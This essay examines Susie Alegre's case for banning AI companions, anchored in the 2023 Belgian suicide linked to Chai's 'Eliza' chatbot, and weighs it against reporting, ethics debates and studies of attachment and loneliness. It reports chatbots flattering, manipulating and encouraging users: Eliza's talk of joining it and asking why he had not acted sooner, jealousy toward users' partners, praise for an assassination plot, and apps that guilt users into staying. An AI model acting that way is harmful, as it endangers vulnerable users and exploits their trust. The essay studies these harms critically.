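# Susie Alegre on AI companions and the Belgian chatbot suicide case

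## The Belgian death of 2023 and what is known about it

Susie Alegre is an international human rights barrister, originally from the Isle of Man, who writes about technology and the freedom to think. She joined the bar in 1997 and practised criminal law and extradition before doing policy work for Amnesty International, the law reform group JUSTICE and the human rights office of the OSCE, Europe's main security organisation, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Dr Susie Alegre*. She was the Isle of Man's commissioner for the interception of communications from 2014 to 2022, and later joined the body that oversees Interpol's files. In 2024 she argued that the law should stop companies from selling AI as a replacement for human relationships. Her argument draws heavily on the suicide in early 2023 of a Belgian man who had spent six weeks in intense conversation with a chatbot. His death was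 one of two things that prompted her book *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024), and she discussed it again in December 2024 when she called for a ban. Outside the man's family and one newspaper, people know much less about the case than the headlines suggested.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or sells as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. The user picks a ready-made character or builds one with a name, picture and temperament, then messages it as they would a person. Replika was the best-known companion app in 2023. The Belgian man used Chai, a smaller competitor, whose characters included a "possessive girlfriend" and a "rockstar boyfriend".

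Each character runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. For every reply, the app gives the model a description of the character and the recent conversation, and the model continues the text. Because that text includes the user's own messages, despairing or mystical messages make a despairing or mystical reply more likely, and nothing in the basic procedure checks whether the reply is true or good for the user. Further training often adds to this, because developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of replies people rated highly, and people tend to like agreement. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. It also has a commercial side. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* describes a workshop where one participant remarked that the companies want to keep the user "pleased".

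### Six weeks with Eliza

Nearly everything public about the case comes from La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the man's widow that the Belgian newspaper published on 28 March. To protect the couple's two young children, the paper called him Pierre and her Claire. Both were in their thirties. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector and had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement, but he put the thesis aside after a publication disappointed him.

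By Claire's account, he began reading about climate change about two years before his death, and it became an obsession. He withdrew from his family. He stopped believing that people could solve the problem and put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. About a year before he died, before any chatbot was involved, he went through a bad period, and Claire urged him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

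Pierre started talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told his wife that it was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she had no need to worry. She paid little attention at first, then noticed him typing more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. She found the saved conversations only after his death, and she let La Libre read them.

The early exchanges were about overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what technology might do about either. The newspaper's journalist found that the chatbot almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. Later the replies grew stranger. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot told him they were dead. It also wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her", and promised that the two of them would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre suggested sacrificing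 himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity.

In the last exchange, the chatbot asked him why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it. It also asked whether he had been suicidal before. He answered that he had been once, after taking a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza.

Claire told La Libre she was certain that her husband would still be alive if not for Eliza. The paper added that a psychiatrist whom Pierre had seen from time to time felt the same.

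Early coverage misidentified the software behind Eliza. La Libre's introduction said the chatbot used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times credited the software to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before correcting its article the next day. Chai had in fact built its model by further training GPT-J, a free, open model from a group called EleutherAI. This affects who might be blamed. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that it would be wrong to hold EleutherAI's model responsible, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

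### The reaction in Belgium and at Chai

Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, had already spoken with the family when the interview appeared. He called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously", as Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reported, and said that publishers could never escape their responsibilities through the use of a technology. According to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), Michel set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's AI Act, which was then in draft. In his statement, he spoke of identifying who was responsible, which some outlets reported as a call for an investigation. The press coverage from that spring mentions no lawsuit or judicial inquiry, so no court appears to have examined the logs or the medical history in public.

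For *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), reporters at the Flemish daily De Standaard built a Chai character, "Shirley", and wrote to it as a depressed person would. The chatbot tried a few times to cheer them up, but moments later it was encouraging suicide. The app never offered a warning or the address of a helpline, though it kept pressing them to buy a subscription at 14 euros a month. The test cannot show what Eliza wrote to Pierre, because Shirley was a different character and the reporters were steering the conversation. It does make the published excerpts easier to believe, and it shows that the app lacked a safeguard that most social networks already had.

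De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that the company meant its chatbots "to be friends", had never wanted to hurt anyone, and had a very small team. A few days later he sent evidence that, on the Monday before La Libre published its interview, Chai had begun showing users who mentioned suicide a message beneath the conversation pointing them to help. His co-founder William Beauchamp told Motherboard that the company had worked around the clock on the feature since hearing of the death. But when Motherboard tried the updated app, the chatbot still produced very harmful material about suicide when explicitly asked.

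Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches at Vlerick Business School, had put the family in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview. In her own interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she went further than anyone else, saying that some of Eliza's more casual, human-sounding replies pointed to a person "having fun with Pierre" through the chatbot. Her evidence for this is thin. She conceded in the same interview that the developers could not type messages in real time and could only load samples of human dialogue into a character beforehand. A model that has learned from human conversation will also produce exclamations and small talk by itself. She placed the app on "the dark web" too, although De Standaard's reporters had simply downloaded it. Her narrower complaint is more convincing. She said the chat should have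 stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up, but it carried on as though nothing had happened.

### What "without Eliza" would have to mean

In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, explained why VRT had dropped the story. VRT and the magazine Knack had heard of the death weeks before it was reported. VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he took medication that can affect behaviour. It was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and it withdrew. Verheyden concluded that a direct link was hard to prove and that the excerpt showed, at most, a chatbot that did not stop him.

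The first half of that seems right, but the second half understates what the app did. It asked a suicidal man why he had not acted sooner and whether he still wanted to "join" it, which is much more than a failure to intervene.

Claire's statement is a counterfactual claim that Pierre would have lived if Eliza had been absent and the rest of his life had been the same. Whether she is right depends largely on what would have taken Eliza's place. With no chatbot at all, Pierre would still have had to survive the stalled thesis, the isolation and two years of mounting dread. He had survived a crisis the year before, which is some evidence that he could have. He might also have taken the same thoughts to another chatbot, or to strangers online, and nobody can guess what would have happened then.

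Suppose instead that Eliza had been available but programmed to break off the role-play and direct him to help at the first mention of suicide. Whether that would have saved him depends on whether the harm came from the last messages or from the weeks of agreement that led up to them. An outsider cannot tell, because La Libre printed only a few undated lines from six weeks of conversation. If the relationship itself did the harm, a warning message comes too late and the argument for banning such products is stronger. If the harm came from the chatbot's failure to direct him to help when he wrote that he wanted to die, then guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a chatbot will say, might have been enough.

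De Standaard reported that Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties before he began talking to Eliza. The chatbot may still have contributed to his death, since six weeks of unbroken agreement may be decisive for someone who is already unwell. But illness could also have caused both the compulsive chatting and the death, in which case the chats were partly a symptom. The Bible verse can be read either way. Pierre said that an earlier suicidal episode followed a sign he attributed to Eliza, which would date the episode to the period of the conversations and so supports Claire. But finding a chatbot's message in a line of scripture would also lead a doctor to ask about psychosis, and VRT could not get an answer to that question.

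Later clinical writing makes Claire's account more plausible without confirming it. Dohnány and colleagues propose in Nature Mental Health that chatbots' tendencies and users' own biases can reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs in vulnerable people, deepening their sense of a relationship with the chatbot and increasing their isolation. This closely resembles Pierre's six weeks, but it is a general framework, not a finding about him. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) warned that chatbots' strong tendency to validate users can aggravate suicidal thinking and turn impulse into action, and advised that suicidal patients not use chatbots at all.

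Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that nobody should confidently blame a chatbot for a suicide, since psychiatrists often fail to foresee the suicides of their own patients. One psychiatrist, Igor Galynker, lost three patients to suicide in nearly forty years, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves. This caution is fair, and it also applies to Pierre's psychiatrist, whose opinion reached the public in one sentence with no sign of whether he or she had read the logs. But the most important difference here is that Pierre, unlike Galynker's patients, wrote to the chatbot about what he was thinking of doing, and it kept the conversation going.

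The record supports a strong criticism of Chai's product but does not establish what caused the death. Retellings have often lost that distinction. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), a partly AI-generated entry in its AI incident database, classes the death as a harm that "directly resulted" from an AI system. It also calls that system ChatGPT-based, a few lines after naming GPT-J. In *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, a report on the news site Inquirer, the chatbot proposes the sacrifice, whereas in La Libre's account the idea was Pierre's.

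### Alegre's version

Alegre is more careful than that about the cause of death. In a 2024 press interview that Practice Source reposted, and again in her December 2024 essay, she attributes to Pierre's widow the claim that he would have lived if not for the chatbot. Other details in the essay match the reports less closely.

Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, writes that Pierre turned to a chatbot "he had created". This is not in any of the 2023 reports. Pierre told his wife that a start-up had made it, and Motherboard wrote of the chatbot "he chose", noting that Eliza was the name of Chai's default character. The novelist Sheila Heti met that character on Chai's website in the summer of 2022, and in The Paris Review's *Hello, World! Part One* she describes its smiling avatar and a status line about loving to listen and help. Users could make copies, one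 of which Heti tried in *Hello, World! Part Two*, so Pierre could have made his own Eliza, but it is much more likely that he used the company's. The slip weakens Alegre's argument, because Chai is more closely tied to what happened if it wrote and named the character and offered it to every newcomer than if Pierre made it himself.

She also writes that the conversations showed an "emotional and romantic reliance". The emotional reliance is well supported: Claire compared Eliza to a drug, and Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, spoke of an extremely strong dependence. The evidence that Pierre's reliance was romantic is weaker. In the lines La Libre printed, the talk of love and the rivalry with Claire come mostly from the chatbot, while Pierre asks for a hug and says he wants to join it.

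Alegre places Pierre's belief that only AI could save the planet in the weeks he spent talking to Eliza. La Libre is inconsistent on this. Claire describes her husband placing all his hopes in artificial intelligence before the conversations began, but the article ends by stating that he acquired the conviction through Eliza. If Claire's chronology is right, the chatbot reinforced a belief Pierre already held. Alegre's essay also leaves out the visit to the emergency department and the turn to religion, so a reader has little reason to wonder how ill Pierre already was.

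## The 2024 book: virtual partners, sex robots and human rights

Alegre wrote her previous book, *Freedom to Think* (2022), in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consultancy collected personal data to predict and influence how people would vote. Two things led her to write again in early 2023. First, ChatGPT had become famous, and people were saying the world no longer needed novelists. In *Righting AI with Susie Alegre*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, she said she had despaired less at the thought of being replaced than at how little the enthusiasts understood about why people write. Then a colleague in Belgium told her about Pierre's death.

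Alegre sees a chatbot that writes novels and a chatbot that talks to a suicidal man as substitutes for people. In the same interview, she described Eliza as replacing Pierre's therapist and his wife. *In defence of the new Luddism* (2024), Wheeler's review for the New Statesman, recounts a more personal grievance. When Alegre asked ChatGPT who she was, it failed to find her despite her 25 years of publications, and when she pressed, it attributed her work to various men.

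Atlantic Books published Alegre's *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* on 2 May 2024, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Dr Susie Alegre's new book 'Human Rights, Robot Wrongs'* (2024). Three of the book's nine chapters bear on companions: "Killer Robots", "Sex Robots" and "Care Bots" (Alegre, 2024).

The chapter titles are a poor guide to their contents. "Killer Robots" deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human control, which Alegre wants states to ban, but it also seems to discuss Pierre. House of Ethics' *"Human Rights, Robot Wrongs" by Susie Alegre*, an admiring chapter-by-chapter review, discusses his death alongside the weapons. The publisher's summary of Ramet's review, *Susie Alegre, Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2025), mentions "killer robots persuading users to commit crimes", presumably referring to the man whose chatbot girlfriend encouraged his plan to kill Queen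 Elizabeth II. The grouping makes some sense for a lawyer, since neither a drone nor a chatbot can stand trial and somebody else has to answer for the death.

The chapter "Sex Robots" is largely about software. In The Evolving Leader's *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre*, another podcast, she said that humanlike machines made for sex turned out to be "really not much of a thing", and that the big industry was chatbots sold as partners and friends, with millions of users. She also said she didn't think Pierre's chatbot had been sold as a relationship, though Chai's romantic characters suggest it was. Her view may explain why he is in the other chapter.

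### From a death to a duty

Alegre starts from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which she treats as a list of what people need to thrive. In the interview that Practice Source reposted, she connected the Belgian case to the right to life, the right to family life and freedom of thought.

Alegre told Pondering AI that the right to life covers suicide. She is right about the law, but the suicide cases that have come before the European Court of Human Rights have mostly involved prisoners, conscripts and psychiatric patients. They were already in the state's charge, whereas Pierre was at home with his phone. The right to family life is easier to connect to the facts, because Claire and the children lost a husband and father.

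Alegre's general case against AI companions relies mostly on the right to freedom of thought. In The Breaker's *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, she explains that this right has three parts: privacy for one's inner thoughts, freedom from manipulation, and freedom from punishment for thoughts alone. It is also absolute, so no reason can justify breaching it, whereas a government may restrict the right to private life for a good enough reason, such as preventing crime.

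A companion app is relevant to the privacy part of the right because users confide in it and the software infers more from what they write. Alegre notes that the drafters of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that turned much of the Declaration into binding law, recognised that guessing at someone's inner life might breach the right even if the guess was wrong. To illustrate punishment, she cites a researcher's claim to detect sexual orientation from a photograph. In a country that outlaws homosexuality, someone could be imprisoned because of such software whether or not it worked. Months of private conversation with a virtual partner would give the authorities much more information than a photograph.

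Her account of manipulation is the most ambitious part of her argument and the most open to challenge. She told The Breaker that anything purporting to replace human interaction is manipulative, whatever it says, because its makers designed it to make people feel they are talking to a person. But Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot. Alegre's answer, in the Pondering AI interview, is that even people who know they are talking to software quickly start treating it as someone who is always there and never judges.

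That is plausible, but readers also weep over characters in novels, and nobody thinks the novelist has violated their freedom of thought. A companion, unlike a novel, adapts to what each user confides, and the company can use what it infers to keep that user talking. Alegre makes this point too, and it supports her argument better than humanlike presentation does. Her broad definition matters because the right is absolute, so if every imitation of a person counts as manipulation, a court could not allow even a harmless one.

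None of these rights gives Claire a direct claim against Chai. Human rights treaties are agreements between states, so they bind governments first. They affect companies through positive obligations, which are a state's duties to act, such as by passing laws, to protect people from one another and from businesses. In Britain, Alegre explains, the Human Rights Act binds public bodies and guides how judges read every other law, and a person can ask a court to review a public body's decision that breaches their rights.

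In Policy Prompt's *Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, Alegre illustrates the point with a European Court of Human Rights case. A pack of stray dogs attacked a woman in Bucharest, who suffered life-changing injuries and later died. Although no official had touched her and the dogs had no owner, the Court held Romania responsible because the authorities knew the strays were dangerous and had not dealt with them. Alegre thinks governments are in the same position with technology companies, since none can now claim to be unaware of the risks.

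The Bucharest ruling concerned physical integrity, which is part of the right to private life. Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) is a closer authority on the right to life itself. A methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. The Court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk, and that states must have suitable laws and regulations.

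In both cases officials knew about a particular danger in a particular place. Belgium could hardly have known about Eliza in January 2023. It became much harder to plead ignorance after its digital minister called Pierre's death a grave precedent. But the Court generally lets states choose how they protect people. The right to life may therefore require a government to act on companion chatbots, and warnings, age limits or a ban might each be enough.

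### Artificial women and the wish for control

Alegre traces the appeal of virtual girlfriends back to Pygmalion. *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls* retells Ovid's version of the myth, in which a Cypriot sculptor, disillusioned with real women, carves one out of ivory and falls in love with it. Venus then brings the statue to life. Alegre's modern equivalent is *The Stepford Wives*, set in a suburb where husbands replace their wives with obedient robots.

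She applies the same criticism to Sophia, a humanoid robot with a woman's face, which became a Saudi citizen in 2017 and later an "innovation champion" for the United Nations Development Programme. Kimberly Nevala, who hosts Pondering AI, pointed out that a country that restricted women's rights had honoured a female figure that its owners could fully control. Alegre agreed that this was regressive. Her other examples include "female" robot chief executives and a technology conference that advertised women speakers who did not exist. In these cases, a company or organiser appears to include women without including any.

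Alegre's objection to virtual partners is different. According to Wheeler, she accepts that people want to feel safe in a relationship but calls the wish for complete control over another person dehumanising. With a chatbot there is no other person, so if anyone is dehumanised, it must be the users, who may lose the habit of dealing with partners who have needs of their own, or real women, if men come to expect the same compliance from them. Both are claims about effects, so they need evidence.

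Users also have less control than they appear to. In early 2023 the company behind Replika abruptly removed its chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play. UnHerd (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who owns a leather shop in Denver and thinks of his chatbot, Lily Rose, as his wife. He called her "a shell of her former self", and was overjoyed when the company restored the feature. Alegre warned on The Evolving Leader that a company could downgrade a relationship in this way and then charge a premium to restore it, which is a reason for concern even for someone who sees nothing wrong with loving a chatbot.

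Wheeler also reports Alegre's worry that chatbots learn from "the loneliness, anger and insecurity" of their users. The software works this way within a single conversation, but one user's anger can affect the replies another receives only if the company trains its model on chat logs. The logs are also a problem when makers withdraw a chatbot, as some have, and Alegre asks what happens to the intimate exchanges left behind. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a consumer privacy review, put a warning label on the Replika app.

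### Care robots

The chapter "Care Bots" extends the argument to people who may have little choice about their company. Wheeler's account of it describes lifting someone into a wheelchair as backbreaking work, but also a chance for conversation, reassurance and touch. Alegre argues that removing this contact dehumanises both the carer and the person in the chair. She said on The Evolving Leader that depriving people of human touch might amount to inhuman and degrading treatment, which human rights law forbids. She would prefer exoskeletons that help carers lift people. House of Ethics also reports her concern about PARO, a furry robotic seal popular in Japanese care homes, whose sensors and microphones record the patients.

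Her main evidence comes from research in Japan, where care robots often ended up in cupboards because staff had to look after them. That is a good reason not to buy the robots, but it is weaker evidence about dignity, since an unused robot doesn't deprive anyone of human contact. After interviewing Alegre, Paul Samson, one of Policy Prompt's hosts, raised the harder problem that ageing societies may have nobody available to do the work. Her objection is strong where a robot would replace a carer, but much weaker where there would otherwise be no carer.

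### What the defenders of sex robots answer

Philosophers had been arguing about sex robots for years before the book appeared. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, finds that most objections claim that sex robots represent women as always available and always consenting, and that this will have bad consequences for real women or for the users. Danaher accepts that the symbolism is troubling but thinks designers could remove it, for example by building a robot that sometimes refuses and otherwise always signals consent clearly. He adds that symbols can change their meaning, and notes that among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband who pays his wife after sex is showing respect.

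So Danaher's judgment of sex robots depends entirely on their consequences, which nobody knew in 2017. Thousands of studies of pornography had produced contradictory results, and he expected research on sex robots to do no better without planning. He proposed treating the robots as a social experiment, with informed users, continuous monitoring, protection for vulnerable people and a willingness to stop.

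In *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reply to a campaign that the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson helped to launch in 2015, modelled on the campaign against killer robots. They argue that banning a technology for personal use needs much stronger justification than regulating it. That justification would have to outweigh the possible benefits, including for some disabled people who lack sexual experience, and policing a ban could intrude on private lives. In *The Ethics of Sex Robots*, Sterri and Earp (2021) prefer harm reduction, which some countries apply to drugs and sex work and which tries to make a practice safer rather than eliminate it. Although the robot itself can "no more be harmed, morally speaking, than your dishwasher", they accept that private sexual behaviour can carry social meanings that hurt others.

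These replies address Alegre's argument about artificial women. If the problem is a compliant design, a better design is an answer, and if it is how users go on to treat real women, she needs evidence of that effect. The replies are much less relevant to a company that can alter a partner overnight, or one that uses a person's confidences to keep them subscribed. A company could still do both with a robot that sometimes says no. Danaher's experiment also raises Alegre's privacy concern, because monitoring its effects means watching people's intimate lives, a risk he acknowledges. He and Alegre might well have agreed about Chai, because releasing a companion app with no response to suicidal users clearly fails both his conditions and hers.

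The sociologist Kislev defends virtual partners more directly. The Nation's *Love in the Time of Chatbots* quotes him saying that "being judgmental is out of the question", because intimacy with AI helps people manage loneliness. Alegre says she isn't judging users either. She criticizes the sellers and disputes the claim that the product relieves loneliness at all.

### Reviews, and the remedy

Wheeler called the book "eye-opening", and House of Ethics praised Alegre for examining what technology does to people instead of debating whether robots deserve rights. The Freethinker's *The end of the world as we know it* (2024) praised the range of topics but found the book "incredibly biased against technological development" and prone to hyperbole, for example when Alegre says that using ChatGPT to help with a eulogy exploits death. It also found "a very diminished notion of human agency" in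 the book, with institutions such as the Strasbourg court protecting helpless people from machines.

The point about agency is only partly fair. Courts do impose rules from above, but the Bucharest case reached Strasbourg because one family complained. Alegre answered the charge of bias on Policy Prompt, saying that she isn't selling AI and that its uses have so little in common that advances in protein folding are no argument for a chatbot doctor. She is right, but she still needs to weigh the benefits of companions, because a legislator deciding whether to restrict them would have to consider what their users could lose.

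Privacy, discrimination, consumer, copyright and criminal laws already apply to AI, and Wheeler quotes Alegre as preferring to enforce them and fill "specific gaps" rather than create "grandiose new global regulators". She told Pondering AI that calls for a worldwide AI treaty give the false impression that no law exists and postpone action until everyone agrees. The bigger obstacle is access to justice, because few people can afford to sue a large technology company. She therefore emphasizes regulators that can act without a private lawsuit, such as data protection authorities and the US Federal Trade Commission.

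Her clearest example of a gap in the law is sexual deepfakes, fake explicit images of real people, which a legislature can close with a single new offence. Companion AI could be another gap. She suggested on Pondering AI that lawmakers might ban its sale to children, or to everyone. A complete ban would go well beyond enforcing existing law, and to justify it she would need to show that consumer, privacy and product rules cannot deal with the harm.

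## The call for a ban, and the evidence on manipulation and loneliness

Alegre argued for a complete ban in a December 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press, published the same week as a new lawsuit against Character.AI, a major companion platform. She proposed that countries outlaw the sale of AI intended as a substitute for emotional relationships between people, and severely punish companies whose products or advertisements seem to get around the law. A young boy at an event had asked her why we don't just ban AI girlfriends, and she thought it was a good question.

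### Coercive control and guardrails

Alegre sees a pattern of coercive control in what chatbots write to their users. Coercive control means isolating and dominating a partner, and some countries treat it as a crime. Eliza told Pierre that it loved him more than his wife did. A Character.AI chatbot told Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who later took his own life, to stay loyal to it and ignore the interest of other women. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the company didn't sell as a companion, told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that he didn't love his wife.

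These messages read like those of a jealous partner, but an abusive partner can watch, threaten and punish, while a chatbot can do little to a user who closes the app. A language model learns from novels and films full of jealous lovers, so it may produce such lines without anyone at the company wanting them. Microsoft, for example, had no obvious reason to want its search assistant to try to break up a marriage. The comparison works better if the abuser is the company, as in Alegre's phrase "corporate coercive control", because a company can measure which replies keep people talking and train its model to produce more of them. Researchers can test whether companion apps hold on to people who want to leave, and whether their users end up more isolated.

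After the deaths of Pierre and Setzer, many people called for guardrails. Alegre told The Breaker that guardrails are "a false flag" because nobody can realistically build ones that stop vulnerable people from being exploited. In the essay she adds that a technical fix ignores the underlying problem, a society flooded with substitutes for people. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) agrees that guardrails are not enough. It describes their absence as one part of the harm, alongside business models that profit from emotional dependence and the damage to users' social skills, and calls for regulation that addresses all three. This still supports requiring guardrails, and one of Alegre's own examples suggests how much they could matter.

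At Christmas 2021 a young man broke into Windsor Castle with a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. At his sentencing hearing in 2023, the prosecution read out long stretches of his conversations with an AI girlfriend. As Alegre paraphrased it to Pondering AI, he asked whether being an assassin made the chatbot think less of him, and it replied that he wasn't like the other boys and was amazing and strong. Alegre argues that a real girlfriend might have told him the plan was a bad idea, found him help or called the police. If the girlfriend had encouraged him instead, she might have faced charges herself.

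Alegre identifies a real gap in her remark about charges, since a chatbot cannot be an accomplice. The rest of her argument depends on who the man would have talked to without the app. He might have had no girlfriend at all, and then nobody would have objected or raised the alarm. By her account, he also already had the plan when he told the chatbot about it. The clearest failure was that the software praised a murder plot when it should have refused to play along, and a guardrail could have prevented that.

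### A ban before the proof

Alegre cites advertising as a precedent for acting early. For decades, Europe has banned subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint for people to notice. She points out that legislators did not wait for proof that it worked. But it was easy to ban because no viewer wanted subliminal messages, and the public would have lost nothing if the fear had been mistaken. A mistaken ban on companion apps could take away something that millions of people choose and that some say helps them.

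The advertising ban also outlawed a technique and left other advertisements legal. A closer equivalent for companions would be a ban on particular ways of manipulating users. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes roughly this approach in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), asking the European Union to ban features designed to be addictive and personalisation that exploits people.

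A sales ban seems to conflict with Alegre's book, where she preferred enforcing existing law to creating new global regulators. She reconciles the two by treating the ban as a small, specific law that one parliament can pass without waiting for a treaty. She writes that European data protection law and the AI Act may already make some companions unlawful, but that finding out could take long and expensive litigation. On Pondering AI, she described a ban, either for everyone or only for buyers under 18, as a way to "put the brakes on" while a society decides what it wants, which suggests that it might be temporary. A temporary ban would be easier to justify on incomplete evidence, but she doesn't describe the ban as temporary in the essay.

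### Manipulating people who know it is software

Alegre claims that anything presented as a replacement for human interaction is manipulative, even when users know they are talking to a machine. Disclosure, the usual legal remedy for deception, does little for these users. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* notes that the EU's rule on telling users they are dealing with AI makes an exception where this is already obvious to a reasonable person.

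Knowing doesn't prevent attachment either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main one, 2,028 people talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers multiplied by a value from −1 to +1, to its internal activity. At the warm end the model joked, expressed feelings and expressed interest in the relationship, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

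People who had a warm version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended, and their desire to seek AI companionship in future was higher by about the same amount. Yet they found the chatbot less engaging as the weeks passed. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, one more developed this pattern than among 11 who discussed political topics with a cold one. The effects on attachment were strongest at moderate warmth, a little above that of a typical model released in 2025.

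So Alegre has a good answer to the objection that users know what they are dealing with. But attachment alone doesn't mean anyone has manipulated them, since people also grow attached to pets and football clubs. The best evidence of manipulation comes from what happens when a user tries to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 per app, and said it was leaving after four exchanges. Two of the researchers classified each reply. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Most commonly, these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others pleaded with the user or described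 physically holding them back. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

Real users may get these replies less often than the simulated users did. Only 12% of real conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, included a goodbye, though more than half of the longest conversations did.

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an experimental companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it replied "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, not enjoyment, so "manipulation"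 is a reasonable word for the tactics. But these people had only just met the chatbot, and even the longest average delay added less than a minute and a half. The effect on someone who has loved a character for months could be much larger, or could have worn off.

In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and to consider the company legally liable, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have more reason to drop needy or coercive pleas than to drop the promise of one more thing, which worked best.

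The results support Alegre's suspicion of the industry but not her definition. Flourish advertises itself as a kind of friend, a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", yet it never tried to stop people from leaving. Of the other five apps, Chai, which Pierre used, had the lowest rate, though its software may have changed a great deal since 2023. Her definition depends only on how a product presents itself, but on this evidence what the chatbot says makes a large difference, and how the company earns its money may too.

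### Loneliness over minutes and over weeks

Alegre also claims that companion apps prey on loneliness and make it worse. The short-term evidence is against her. De Freitas (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Much of the relief seems to come from feeling heard. In one study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

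Trials lasting several weeks have found much less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

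People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The evidence on conversation topics is firmer because participants were assigned to groups at random. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

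The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in social or emotional health after four weeks between people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones. Those assigned to discuss their feelings finished with worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, but the difference was very small (0.06 of a standard deviation). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

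These trials are better evidence about the average user than about Pierre. Most participants chatted for a few minutes a day, whereas Pierre's wife, Claire, saw him typing more and more frantically. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 50,000, a trial of 2,000 people would almost certainly not include such a case.

In the newest trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, and the difference persisted two weeks after the trial. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Their general mood did not improve. The participants knew how long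 they had to abstain, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

This supports Alegre's general worry that software takes the place of people, but it complicates her case for banning companions. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics were about relationships or personal reflection. A ban on companions would not affect that kind of use.

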